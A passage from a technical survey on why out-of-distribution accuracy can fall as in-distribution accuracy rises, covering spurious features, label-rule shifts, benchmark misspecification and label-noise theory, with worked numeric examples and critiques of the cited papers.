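The two-feature classifier seems to support their claim about classification. If r stays at 1 and the variance of the spurious noise rises from 1 to 9, the equal-weight classifier's accuracy falls from 92% to 74%, below the 84% of the classifier that uses only the core feature. The ranking again reverses only when this variance exceeds 3.

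In the version published in 2023, Teney and colleagues moved the theorem to an appendix and called the theoretical possibility of a negative trend "quite obvious". Their main contribution is a set of negative trends measured on real data. They also informally order the patterns by the size of the shift that produces them: mild shifts give a positive trend, larger ones a vertical spread or no clear pattern, still larger ones a negative trend, and the most severe a flat line at low accuracy.

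The two-feature example doesn't follow this ordering, though the ordering is plausible as a rule of thumb. As r falls from 1 to −1, the trend goes from positive to negative if the models differ in w, and from positive to flat, without becoming negative, if they differ in u. The pattern therefore depends on how the models differ as well as on the size of the shift.

### Why training uses the spurious feature at all

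In the two-feature example, any method that maximises ID accuracy has to use the spurious feature, because the core feature is noisy and the spurious one adds information about the label. If the core feature had a noise variance of c instead of 1, the best ID weight on the spurious feature would be w = c, which approaches zero as the noise does. But image classifiers still use the background to recognise cows, even though a cow's shape identifies it almost perfectly.

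Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why classifiers fail under distribution shift even on tasks designed to be as easy as possible. Each restriction on the tasks rules out a simpler explanation for the failure. The core features determine the label completely, and their distribution never changes. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the core features within each class. The classifier receives the two kinds of feature as separate inputs.

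In the easiest task, the core feature equals the label y, and the spurious feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, so only four distinct points occur. A max-margin classifier separates the classes with the widest possible gap. For these four points, that gap lies along the core feature whatever the value of p, so the classifier puts no weight on the spurious feature, even with a strong correlation such as p = 0.9. Nagarajan and colleagues identified two properties of training data, which they call skews, that change this outcome.

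The geometric skew arises because larger samples contain more cases that are hard to classify from the core feature. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger dataset. Most training examples belong to the majority, in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The smaller minority is less likely to include a hard case.

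Suppose the hardest majority examples have a core feature of ±1 and the hardest minority examples ±3, and the spurious feature is always ±1. With weights a and b on the core and spurious features, the max-margin classifier minimises a² + b² subject to

a + b ≥ 1 (majority)

3a − b ≥ 1 (minority).

The solution is a = b = 0.5, which weights the two features equally even though the core feature alone would classify everything correctly. Reversing the spurious feature of a majority example whose core feature is 1 would make its score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is on the boundary. If the core feature of the hardest minority examples had also been ±1, the solution would have been a = 1 and b = 0.

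Nagarajan and colleagues' first theorem gives limits for the spurious weight in general. Let k be the length of the smallest core-only weight vector that separates the minority with a margin of 1, divided by the length of the one that separates all the data. With a spurious feature of ±1, the informal version is

1 − 2√k ≤ spurious weight ≤ 1/k − 1.

When k = 0.01, the weight must be at least 0.8, and when k = 0.9, it must be below about 0.11. The limits are much looser for ratios in between. At k = 1/3, as in the example above, the theorem allows any weight from below zero to 2. The lower limit also assumes that separating the classes with core features alone requires fairly large weights, since otherwise a shortcut offers little benefit.

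The statistical skew affects classifiers trained by gradient descent for a limited time, even where the geometry is harmless. In the four-point task, the first update increases the spurious weight in proportion to 2p − 1, the strength of the correlation. Later updates have to reverse this increase, but they shrink as the classifier becomes more confident.

The process is simple enough to follow exactly under the exponential loss, which penalises each example by e to the power of minus its score. The spurious weight b stops growing when majority and minority examples pull on it equally hard:

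p·e^(−b) = (1 − p)·e^b, so b = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9, b settles near 1.1. The core weight a keeps growing, but only logarithmically in training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate). The relative weight w = b/a therefore shrinks slowly, reaching 0.25 at a time of about 130, 0.1 at about 100,000 and 0.05 at about 6 billion. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same 1/ln t decay in their second theorem, with a factor that rises with p, for all their easy tasks without a geometric skew.

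One experiment isolated this effect in neural networks. It started from images with no spurious feature and made two copies of them, adding a feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other, so that the two groups were equally hard to separate. The first group was then duplicated until it was ten times as large as the second. This duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the duplicated data were less robust to changes in the spurious feature, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

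The theorems also show that linear classifiers on the easy tasks do not rely on the spurious feature when neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect this reliance to have other causes in harder tasks and deeper networks.

These results explain why classifiers rely on spurious features, but that reliance alone doesn't make a trend negative. In the four-point task, every classifier with w below 1 has 100% ID accuracy. Suppose the shift reverses the spurious feature and makes it five times as large. A classifier with w = 0.1 still gets everything right, because its score is 1 − 0.5, while one with w = 0.25 gets everything wrong, because its score is 1 − 1.25. The points form a vertical line at 100% ID accuracy, since the classifiers can reach that accuracy without the spurious feature. A negative trend requires the spurious feature to improve ID accuracy, as it does when the core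 feature is noisy or hard to learn from limited data.

### Curves between subpopulations

Often a shift changes only how common each type of example is. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied such shifts on six image datasets. For each dataset they trained 500 models, combining five architectures with different learning rates, batch sizes and training times. The training data contained a majority and a minority subpopulation, and the OOD test set contained equal numbers of each.

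In three of the six datasets that Liang and colleagues studied, the subpopulation was correlated with the label. In one, for example, 88% of the cats were indoors and 88% of the dogs were outdoors. In the other three, the minority subpopulation was rare but not spuriously correlated with the label. Plots of minority accuracy against majority accuracy formed a curve that they call a "moon shape". In the datasets with a spurious correlation, the curve had a turning point. On one side of it, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose, and on the other side both rose together. Probit axes made the relation close to linear in the datasets without a spurious correlation, but it stayed curved in those with one.

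The overall trend can hide a good deal of this. With a 90:10 mixture in-distribution,

ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

If minority accuracy changes by s points for every point gained on the majority, the slope of the trend on the raw axes is (0.5 + 0.5s)/(0.9 + 0.1s). The slope is negative only when s is between −9 and −1, so a model that gains five points on the majority and loses two or three on the minority still improves on the OOD test set. The trend is flat at s = −1. For example, if majority accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while minority accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, ID accuracy rises from 87% to 91% and OOD accuracy stays at 75%.

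The features from the earlier example can produce a curve with a turning point. Suppose the spurious feature has r = 1 in the majority and r = −1 in the minority, and the models learn the spurious feature first, then the core feature, and finally discard the nuisance feature and some of the spurious one.

| Weights (core, spurious, nuisance) | Majority | Minority | ID (90:10) | OOD (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
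| 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 76% | 24% | 71% | 50% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 88% | 50% | 84% | 69% |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 91% | 67% | 89% | 79% |

OOD accuracy is flat while the models learn only the spurious feature and rises once they learn the core feature. This sequence is hypothetical, and the real experiments don't establish that networks learn in this order, but it explains how a change in the mix of examples can bend or flatten the trend. The skill–difficulty model ruled out negative trends under such changes by assuming that a more skilled model is at least as good on every example. That assumption fails when a model relies on a spurious feature, because the model gets worse on the minority examples.

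The best evidence that the correlation causes the curvature is a controlled experiment by Liang and colleagues. They had models sort images from four CIFAR-10 classes into things that move by air and things that move by land. They kept the training set at 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals and varied only the correlation between being a vehicle and moving by air. The stronger the correlation, the more the plot curved. The curve also appeared in networks trained from scratch and with three training methods designed to cope with distribution shift.

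The curve is a property of trained models, though, and doesn't follow from the data alone. A classifier could choose between any two models on the curve by tossing a biased coin for each image, and its accuracies would lie on the straight line between those two points. None of the trained models lay near that line.

One of Liang and colleagues' two theoretical accounts is a simulation with Gaussian core and spurious features, in which logistic regression produced a similar curve. The curve bent more when there were more spurious features or a larger majority. It disappeared when training ran to convergence, because the classifiers then reached nearly perfect accuracy on both groups. The curves for real networks, however, persisted no matter how long the networks were trained.

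The other account is a theorem that the accuracy gap between subpopulations grows in proportion to the spurious correlation. It assumes that an image depends on its subpopulation only through its label. Under this assumption, indoor cats look just like outdoor cats, so the images contain no spurious feature. The subpopulations differ only in how many cats they contain, and for any classifier

accuracy gap = (difference in the share of cats) × (accuracy on cats − accuracy on dogs).

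If 88% of indoor images and 12% of outdoor images show cats, a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 75% of dogs is right on 93% of indoor images and 77% of outdoor ones. The gap comes entirely from a bias towards answering "cat". Some of the measured curvature may therefore come from class balance rather than reliance on the background. The controlled experiment can't separate the two, because strengthening the correlation also changes the share of each class within each subpopulation.

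Spurious correlations also undermine Baek and colleagues' label-free estimates. In the three datasets without such a correlation, agreement between models matched accuracy almost perfectly. In the other three, the agreement curve lay above the accuracy curve, so estimates based on agreement would be systematically too high. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned the same spurious correlation to varying degrees and so made the same mistakes.

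## What happens when the shift reverses the relation between features and labels?

Some shifts change which inputs occur but not their correct labels. When photographs of cows shift from grass to sand, the correct label is still "cow." Other shifts change which label is likely for the same input. A manager with a college degree may be likely to earn more than $50,000 in California but unlikely to in Puerto Rico, so a classifier that predicts income from job and education needs a different answer in each place.

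An X-shift, or covariate shift, changes which inputs (X) occur, while a Y|X-shift changes the probabilities of the labels (Y) for a given input. Under a pure X-shift, a classifier that always chooses the most probable label for each input is the best possible on both distributions. Under a Y|X-shift, the best possible in-distribution classifier may do badly on the shifted data, and more training data from the original distribution won't help.

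### Labels flipped at random

Suppose there are two classes, the inputs stay the same, and the shift flips each label independently with probability ρ. A correct answer remains correct if the label doesn't flip, and a wrong answer becomes correct if it does. With a as the accuracy before flipping,

OOD accuracy = (1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a.

On the raw axes, this is a straight line with slope 1 − 2ρ.

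| ID accuracy a | OOD, ρ = 0.1 | OOD, ρ = 0.3 | OOD, ρ = 0.5 | OOD, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 74% | 62% | 50% | 32% |
| 90% | 82% | 66% | 50% | 26% |

The trend is flat when half the labels flip and negative when more than half do. The points never scatter around it, because the formula depends on the model only through its in-distribution accuracy, a. On probit axes the line bends, because no model's accuracy under the shift can exceed 1 − ρ when ρ is below 0.5.

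If the inputs change too, a is the accuracy on the new inputs with the old labels. If a is linear in ID accuracy with slope b, then accuracy under the full shift is linear in ID accuracy with slope b(1 − 2ρ).

Negative trends are much harder to produce by flipping labels when there are many classes. If a fraction ρ of the labels flip, each to one of the other K − 1 classes at random, a wrong answer becomes right with probability only ρ/(K − 1), and the slope is 1 − ρK/(K − 1). With ten classes, the trend turns negative only if more than 90% of the labels change.

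### Reversal in one region

Few real shifts would flip most labels everywhere. More plausibly, the label rule reverses for some inputs and holds for the rest. Suppose it reverses for 30% of the data. The table gives each model's correct answers as a percentage of all the data.

| Model | Right outside the region (of 70) | Right inside, before (of 30) | ID accuracy | Right inside, after | OOD accuracy |
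|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 80% | 10 | 70% |
| B | 62 | 28 | 90% | 2 | 64% |
| C | 68 | 22 | 90% | 8 | 76% |

Before the shift, B is more accurate than A both inside and outside the region, but after the shift it is 6 points less accurate. When accuracy depends on a single skill, changing only the mix of examples could never cause this reversal. It happens here because the labels reverse inside the region, so the model that learned the old rule better makes more errors there.

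Between two models, ID accuracy changes by the sum of the gains inside and outside the region, while OOD accuracy changes by the gain outside minus the gain inside. The trend is therefore negative when models gain more inside the region than outside. B gained 8 points inside and 2 outside, while C gained 2 inside and 8 outside, so they have the same ID accuracy but C is 12 points more accurate after the shift. If a collection included both kinds of model, a plot of OOD against ID accuracy would show scattered points.

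These gains are shares of all the data, so if the reversed region is small, accuracy inside it must rise much faster than accuracy outside it to make the trend negative. If accuracy rises at the same rate everywhere, reversing 30% of the data gives a slope of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, the same as flipping 30% of the labels at random. For the slope to be negative, accuracy inside the region must rise more than 70/30 ≈ 2.3 times as fast as accuracy outside it. If the region holds only 10% of the data, the factor is 9.

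The rule may also reverse only partly. If labels inside the region flip with probability ρ, the change in OOD accuracy is the gain outside the region plus (1 − 2ρ) times the gain inside it. With ρ = 0.7, B would score 1.2 points below A instead of 6.

### Tabular data

Tabular data about people or events is a good place to look for Y|X-shifts, because it usually leaves out something that affects the label. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), give the example of disease, whose prevalence may depend on unrecorded lifestyle and social factors that vary from place to place. An image, by contrast, usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. This may be one reason the linear trend looks so robust in image research.

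Liu and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model, each with 200 settings, on census and traffic data. Accuracy can drop because labels depend on inputs differently in the new data or because the new inputs are harder. To separate the two causes, they reweighted the original and new data towards inputs common in both. Any change in accuracy on these shared inputs must come from a change in how labels depend on inputs.

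The table gives the accuracy drop for the best configuration of XGBoost, a decision-tree method, and the share of that drop due to the Y|X-shift. R² is for a straight line fitted to all the models.

| Task and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share from Y\|X-shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Residential mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
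| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

The fit is clearly worse in the five settings where a change in the label rule accounts for most of the drop than in those where X-shift does. But there are only two X-shift settings, and Liu and colleagues created one of them, the shift from younger to older people, by resampling Californians. Among the other five, the fit doesn't consistently worsen as the label rule's share of the drop grows, since the taxi data have both the largest share and the best fit.

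R² doesn't distinguish a flat line from scatter or show whether a trend is positive or negative, so these numbers aren't evidence of a negative trend. Randomly flipping labels would produce a flat line only if about half of them were flipped, and it would never produce scatter. Liu and colleagues report that the ranking of methods changes substantially from one Y|X-shift to another. That fits better with labeling rules that change more for some inputs than for others.

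They also looked for such regions directly. For the income task, they trained one model on each place, again weighted towards shared inputs, and fitted a small decision tree to how much the two models' predictions differed. Between California and Puerto Rico, the predictions differed most for college-educated people in business and educational jobs. This group resembles the 30% region in the example, although a difference in the label rule needn't be a complete reversal. The sign of the trend would depend on whether the models that were more accurate in California had gained their extra accuracy mainly on these people.

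Most shifts in this testbed were Y|X-shifts. In 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs where performance dropped by more than 8 points, the changed relation between features and labels accounted for over half of the drop, though the figure is 80% in the paper's introduction. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised 2025) extends the study to eight datasets and 90,000 model configurations. Y|X-shifts were again the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

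### How far must a spurious feature weaken?

Reversing a spurious feature's correlation with the label is an intermediate case. If the core features completely determine the label, the reversal changes only which inputs occur. If the core features are noisy, as in the two-feature example, the spurious feature also helps predict the label, so the reversal changes the most probable label for some inputs.

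In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues asked when a shift is severe enough to expose a model's reliance on spurious features. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the shifted data. On a well-specified benchmark, models that ignore the spurious features do better. Koyejo, a co-author, gives a medical example in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). In one dataset, many X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet, but a test set full of treated patients would not reveal this.

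Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition in words. The spurious correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to its noise.

For Gaussian features, a short calculation gives the exact threshold. Assume that the core and spurious features have independent noise and that the shift multiplies the spurious feature's mean by r. Let k be the ID probit of the best classifier that uses only the core feature, and K that of the best classifier that uses both. The spurious feature then contributes K² − k² to the square of K. After the shift, the core-only classifier still scores k, while the other scores

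(k² + r(K² − k²))/K.

The core-only classifier wins when this is less than k, which simplifies to

r < k/(K + k).

Because K is larger than k, the threshold always lies between 0 and ½. The spurious relation therefore has to lose more than half its strength, but it doesn't have to reverse. If the core feature alone gives 84% accuracy and both features give 92%, the threshold is 0.41. If the core feature alone gives 69% and both give 98%, the threshold is 0.2, so the spurious relation has to lose four-fifths of its strength.

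Extra noise can have the same effect while r stays at 1, but only if the variance of the spurious noise grows by a factor of more than 1 + K²/k². This threshold is 3 in the 84% example and 17 in the 69% example.

The shift in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, is well past the threshold. A classifier that used only colour would be right 90% of the time in one domain and 10% of the time in another, where the relation between colour and label is reversed. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did well in the domains with the usual relation and poorly in the reversed one. Adding a training domain where the usual relation was weaker left a large gap between accuracy in the worst domain and the median, but adding one where the relation was reversed made the gap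 much smaller.

Datasets that reverse the relation between features and labels are uncommon. According to *OoD Bench* (2022), research had long focused on diversity shift, such as a change from photographs to sketches, before Colored MNIST drew attention to reversed correlations.

### Does a well-specified benchmark break the line?

Salaudeen and colleagues also conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when their conditions hold. In their later paper on aggregation, they define the line as holding when, for some constants a and ε, every classifier's ID probit is within ε of a times its OOD probit.

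The Gaussian example shows why a well-specified benchmark violates this. With k = 1, K = 1.41 and r = 0, the core-only classifier scores 1 probit on both distributions, while the classifier that uses both features scores 1.41 in-distribution and 0.71 after the shift. No value of a brings ε below 0.41, so no line through the origin passes close to both points.

The argument has a gap because a real plot contains only the models that someone has trained. In the nuisance-feature example with r = 0, all the models lie exactly on a rising line, yet the benchmark is well specified, since the core-only classifier beats all of them.

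Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading OOD datasets, found accuracy on the line in most of them, and took this as a sign that those datasets are misspecified. The pattern could also mean that the tested models rely on the spurious features to about the same degree. A better test would include models trained to ignore those features.

A benchmark without accuracy on the line does not necessarily test whether models rely on spurious features. Assigning the shifted labels by coin toss would also remove the rising line, but the results would reveal nothing about spurious features. Stanford HAI summarises the paper's advice as preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues' suggestion to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, is more useful because these give a reason to expect that a particular correlation has changed.

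Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on its purpose. A shift that preserves spurious correlations is a poor choice for testing resistance to them, but it is the right choice for estimating accuracy at a particular new hospital where they persist.

### Reversals hidden in an average

In the regional example, the average over all the data can rise while accuracy inside the region falls. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* looks for such regions in real benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of a given size on which the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is as low as possible. They used one group of models to choose the subsets and another to test them.

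On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the new images was 0.86 for the full set but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total). Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on about 1,000 images, including infrared shots and partly hidden animals. In PACS, which tests recognition of sketches, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below contained only 6% of the images.

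Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples aren't simply the hardest ones. Testing on separate models also makes it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of the models used for the search. But new examples of the same kind might not behave the same way, because the search picked these examples for their negative correlation.

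A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. Suppose that, for each point of in-distribution accuracy gained, accuracy under shift falls by 0.1 points on 77% of the images and rises by 3 points on the rest. Overall accuracy under shift then rises by 0.77 × (−0.1) + 0.23 × 3 ≈ 0.6 points. The decline on the larger subset could be very consistent across models and still be too small to matter much. A negative correlation can also arise without any label changing, if a spurious feature misleads the better models.

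### When the source of a text predicts its label

*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reverses a correlation by a controlled amount to study provenance shift, a change in the relation between a text's source and its label. For example, a clinic may at first contribute notes mostly about patients with drug problems, and later contribute notes about a random sample of patients. A model that has learned to recognise the clinic's style will then overestimate drug abuse there.

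In training, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label. The OOD test set swapped these shares. The two sources remained equally common overall, as did the two labels, so a change in class balance or in the mix of sources could not explain a loss of accuracy.

Such a swap produces a negative trend more easily than a balanced test set does. Suppose a model gains 4 points on texts that follow the training pattern and loses 2 points on those that go against it. Its ID accuracy rises by 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 points. Its accuracy would rise by 1 point on a balanced test set but fall by 0.8 points after the swap.

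Tan and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy across groups of examples. On three datasets, covering drug abuse, hospital mortality and hate speech, they found no strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution worst-group accuracy. Out-of-distribution worst-group accuracy did correlate strongly with the strength of the shift, with R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97.

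The lack of correlation is weak evidence that the linear trend has broken down. It rests on five runs per dataset that differed only in their random seeds. With five points, even a correlation of 0.87 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Runs this similar probably also cover a narrow range of ID accuracies, which by itself lowers R².

The close relation between accuracy and shift strength is a separate matter, because it compares the same model on different test sets. If a model is right on 95% of the texts that follow the training pattern and 60% of those that don't, its overall accuracy is 88% in-distribution, 77.5% on a balanced set and 67% after the swap. For any model, accuracy changes linearly with the share of texts that follow the pattern. The slope measures how much the model depends on the source, but the line can't help anyone choose between models before the labels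 arrive.

By the same reasoning, the groups in this study are probably fairly broad, such as all the texts from one source. A fixed model's accuracy on positive texts from one clinic shouldn't depend on how many such texts the test set contains.

The training curves are better evidence about the trend. ID worst-group accuracy was high from early in training, while OOD worst-group accuracy rose slowly or fell, and a gap remained at every checkpoint. Discarding training texts until the source no longer predicted the label raised average OOD worst-group accuracy from 0.57 to 0.65, more than any more elaborate method did. But Tan and colleagues tested only one direction of shift, and they cite earlier work in which the results varied with the direction.

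## How can label noise in training make the trend negative?

Label noise, meaning wrong labels, changes what a classifier learns when it is in the training set. In the test set, it affects accuracy through the label-flip formula from the previous section. Sanyal and colleagues argue that a classifier that fits wrong training labels exactly can keep high accuracy on clean in-distribution data but do badly after a shift, and that this can make the trend negative.

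### Memorising a wrong label

Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 1 to one signal feature, which is +1 or −1 and always matches the true class. To fit a mislabelled training example with a signal of +1, the classifier has to give it a negative score, say −1. The signal contributes +1, and the classifier can't make the weight negative because it uses the same weight to classify the correctly labelled examples. Nuisance features that happen to distinguish this example from the others therefore have to contribute −2.

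If there are 10,000 nuisance features, each of them standard normal noise, the classifier can spread the correction across them, giving each a weight of about −2/10,000 times its value in the mislabelled example. On a fresh example, these weights add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.02 to the score. After 100 memorised labels, the standard deviation is about 0.2, which almost never outweighs a signal of ±1, so ID accuracy stays near 100%.

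Suppose a shift moves every nuisance feature by 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation, in the direction that lowers the score. These small changes add up, and every score falls by about 1.6. Examples with a signal of +1 now score about −0.6, so the classifier gets that whole class wrong and its accuracy drops to about 50%. If it had memorised only 25 wrong labels, the scores would have fallen by 0.8 and accuracy would still be about 99%.

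### Three conditions and a bound

Sanyal and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about linear classifiers. They assume that some linear rule using only the signal features gets every true label right. The shift adds a random vector δ to the input, which is zero on the signal features. On the nuisance features, the entries of δ are independent, with means νᵢ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The nuisance features may be related to the label, so they can include spurious features.

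Let wᵢ be the learned weights and N the number of nuisance features with a nonzero weight. The sums below run over those N features. The theorem has three conditions:

C1 (bounded sensitivity): τ ≤ |wᵢ| ≤ M for each of the N features

C2 (negative alignment): −Σwᵢνᵢ ≥ γΣ|wᵢ|, with γ > 0

C3 (small margin): score(x) ≤ τγN for every input x that the classifier puts in the positive class

C1 sets a smallest weight τ and a largest weight M. In C2, γ measures how strongly the average shift pushes against the classifier's weights. C3 limits how far inputs can lie from the decision boundary. Theorem 1 then says that, for any input with a positive score,

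probability that the shift makes the score zero or negative ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ)

Γ = N(τγ − C/N)²/(2σ²M²),

where C is the largest positive score.

The shift changes the score by Σwᵢδᵢ, and the proof compares the mean of this sum with its random variation. By C1 and C2, the mean is at most −τγN and the standard deviation is at most about σM√N. An input that starts with a score of C or less can stay positive only if the sum exceeds its mean by at least τγN − C. By a standard tail bound, this happens with probability at most e^(−Γ), so the score stops being positive with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ). This lower bound rises quickly once τγN exceeds C, because τγN grows with N while the bound on the standard deviation grows only with √N.

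The table shows this for τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, C = 2 and σ = 1. The figures are calculated from the formula; Sanyal and colleagues do not report them. The last column gives the actual probability for an input with a score of exactly 2, if the shift is normally distributed and only just satisfies C2.

| Nuisance features in use (N) | Γ | Guaranteed probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
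| 40 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 22% | 76% |
| 75 | 2.04 | 87% | 98% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 99% | 99.9% |

Doubling the number of nuisance features in use from 50 to 100 raises the guarantee from 22% to 99%, provided the largest score stays at 2. If the scores grew in proportion to N, C3 could fail at every N.

Theorem 1 covers only inputs in the positive class. The same shift makes negative scores more negative, so it doesn't harm correctly classified inputs in the negative class. With balanced classes, such a shift therefore drives accuracy towards 50%, not zero.

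### Does label noise raise the nuisance weights?

Label noise appears in Proposition 3, not in Theorem 1. The proposition is about the weight vector with the smallest squared length that fits all n training labels exactly. Each example has d features. The first is the signal, with mean v and variance 1, and the others are standard normal noise. The label of example i is its signal value times ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is −1 if the label is flipped and 1 otherwise.

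Let u be the shortest vector of nuisance weights that would reproduce the ξᵢ by itself. Suppose u is longer than some constant C (not the largest score in Theorem 1) with probability at least 1 − β, and d is large enough compared with log n. Then, with probability at least 0.9 − β, the largest nuisance weight is at least a constant times C. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that flipped labels force nuisance weights up. Without noise, they argue, C would have to be small and the bound would be vacuous.

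That last step doesn't hold. The nuisance features are symmetric noise, so reversing all their signs for one example leaves their distribution unchanged. Fitting random signs is therefore exactly as hard as fitting all ones, and the condition gives the same C and β with or without label noise.

The conclusion itself is still correct in some cases, as a direct calculation shows. If d is much larger than n, the nuisance features of different examples are nearly perpendicular, and the length of the nuisance weight vector depends on the share η of flipped labels and on R = n(1 + v²)/d. Compared with clean labels, noise multiplies this length by about

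√(q² + (1 − q²)(1 + R)²), with q = 1 − 2η.

| R | Length with clean labels | Length with 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 2.54 |

When R is small, noise makes little difference, because this interpolator relies on nuisance features even when the labels are clean. R grows with the number of training examples. With clean labels, more data eventually reduces the nuisance weights, but with noisy labels they keep growing as long as the approximation holds. This supports the claim that larger noisy datasets can make a classifier more vulnerable.

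### From one classifier to a trend

The theorem bounds the errors of a single classifier. A negative trend also requires classifiers with higher ID accuracy to be more vulnerable, which the theorem doesn't establish.

Sanyal and colleagues try to make the connection in a corollary that relaxes C3. For each class, they consider the share of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class with a score within τγN/2 of zero. They define ρ as the larger of the two shares. A larger ρ raises the lower bound on how often the shift changes the prediction. They add that 1 − ρ is an upper bound on ID error, and conclude that a larger ρ means higher OOD error and lower ID error.

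The second claim doesn't follow, because ρ is defined without reference to the labels. If a classifier has no ID errors and a positive ρ, reversing every true label leaves ρ unchanged but raises the ID error to 100%, which is more than 1 − ρ. Counting only correctly classified inputs in ρ would make the claim true, but the bound would still be weak. A classifier that predicts each class half the time has a ρ of at most 0.5, so the bound could never guarantee an ID error below 50%. A falling upper bound also doesn't mean that the error falls.

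The corollary has two other problems. It counts changed predictions, even though changing an incorrect ID prediction makes it correct. It also allows a mixture of two shifts, one that lowers scores and one that raises them, and treats both as changing predictions in the same class. In fact, lowering scores can change only positive predictions, and raising them can change only negative ones. Suppose 90% of inputs have positive scores and the shift raises scores 99% of the time. At most about 11% of predictions can then change, yet the formula can give a lower bound of almost 90%.

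A small example shows the conditions needed for a negative trend. The signal is ±1 plus noise of variance 0.15, and it has a weight of 1. Each nuisance feature has a variance of 0.1, and the shift moves it by 0.25 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight.

| Nuisance features in use | Size of each weight | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 97.7% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 98.5% | 51% |
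| 100 | 0.04 | 99.3% | 75% |

ID accuracy depends on the sum of the squared nuisance weights, and the damage from the shift depends mainly on the sum of their absolute values. The second classifier has more nuisance weights than the first, but they are smaller. The sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.64 and the sum of absolute values rises from 5 to 8, so ID accuracy rises while OOD accuracy falls. The third classifier's weights are all smaller than the second's, and both accuracies are higher.

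Memorising more labels therefore isn't enough to make the trend negative. If it only made the same nuisance weights larger, both accuracies would fall and the trend would be positive. The classifier in Proposition 3 puts some weight on every nuisance feature, so N cannot grow for that classifier as it does between the first two rows.

### Larger training sets in simulation

Sanyal and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with 300 features, one of which was the signal. They flipped 20% of the training labels by default and trained logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many weights to zero. Both test sets had clean labels.

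With label noise, models trained on more data used more nuisance features and put larger weights on them, and the increase was steeper at higher noise rates. As the training set grew, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell, so the trend was negative. With clean labels, both accuracies rose. Strengthening the penalty also raised both, even with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the sign of the trend therefore depends on whether the models differ in training-set size or in regularisation, which matches the two steps in the table.

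In this simulation, extra data does harm only over an intermediate range of training set sizes. Nuisance features carry no information about the label, so with a fixed number of features and unlimited data, their weights would shrink towards zero. A linear classifier with 300 features also can't keep fitting every wrong label as the training set grows.

The larger problem is how the shift was chosen. For each trained model, the mean of the shift on each nuisance feature was −0.25 times the sign of the model's weight on that feature. Each model was therefore tested on a different OOD distribution, chosen to lower its accuracy. Miller and colleagues had already shown that shifts chosen with knowledge of the classifier can break the trend.

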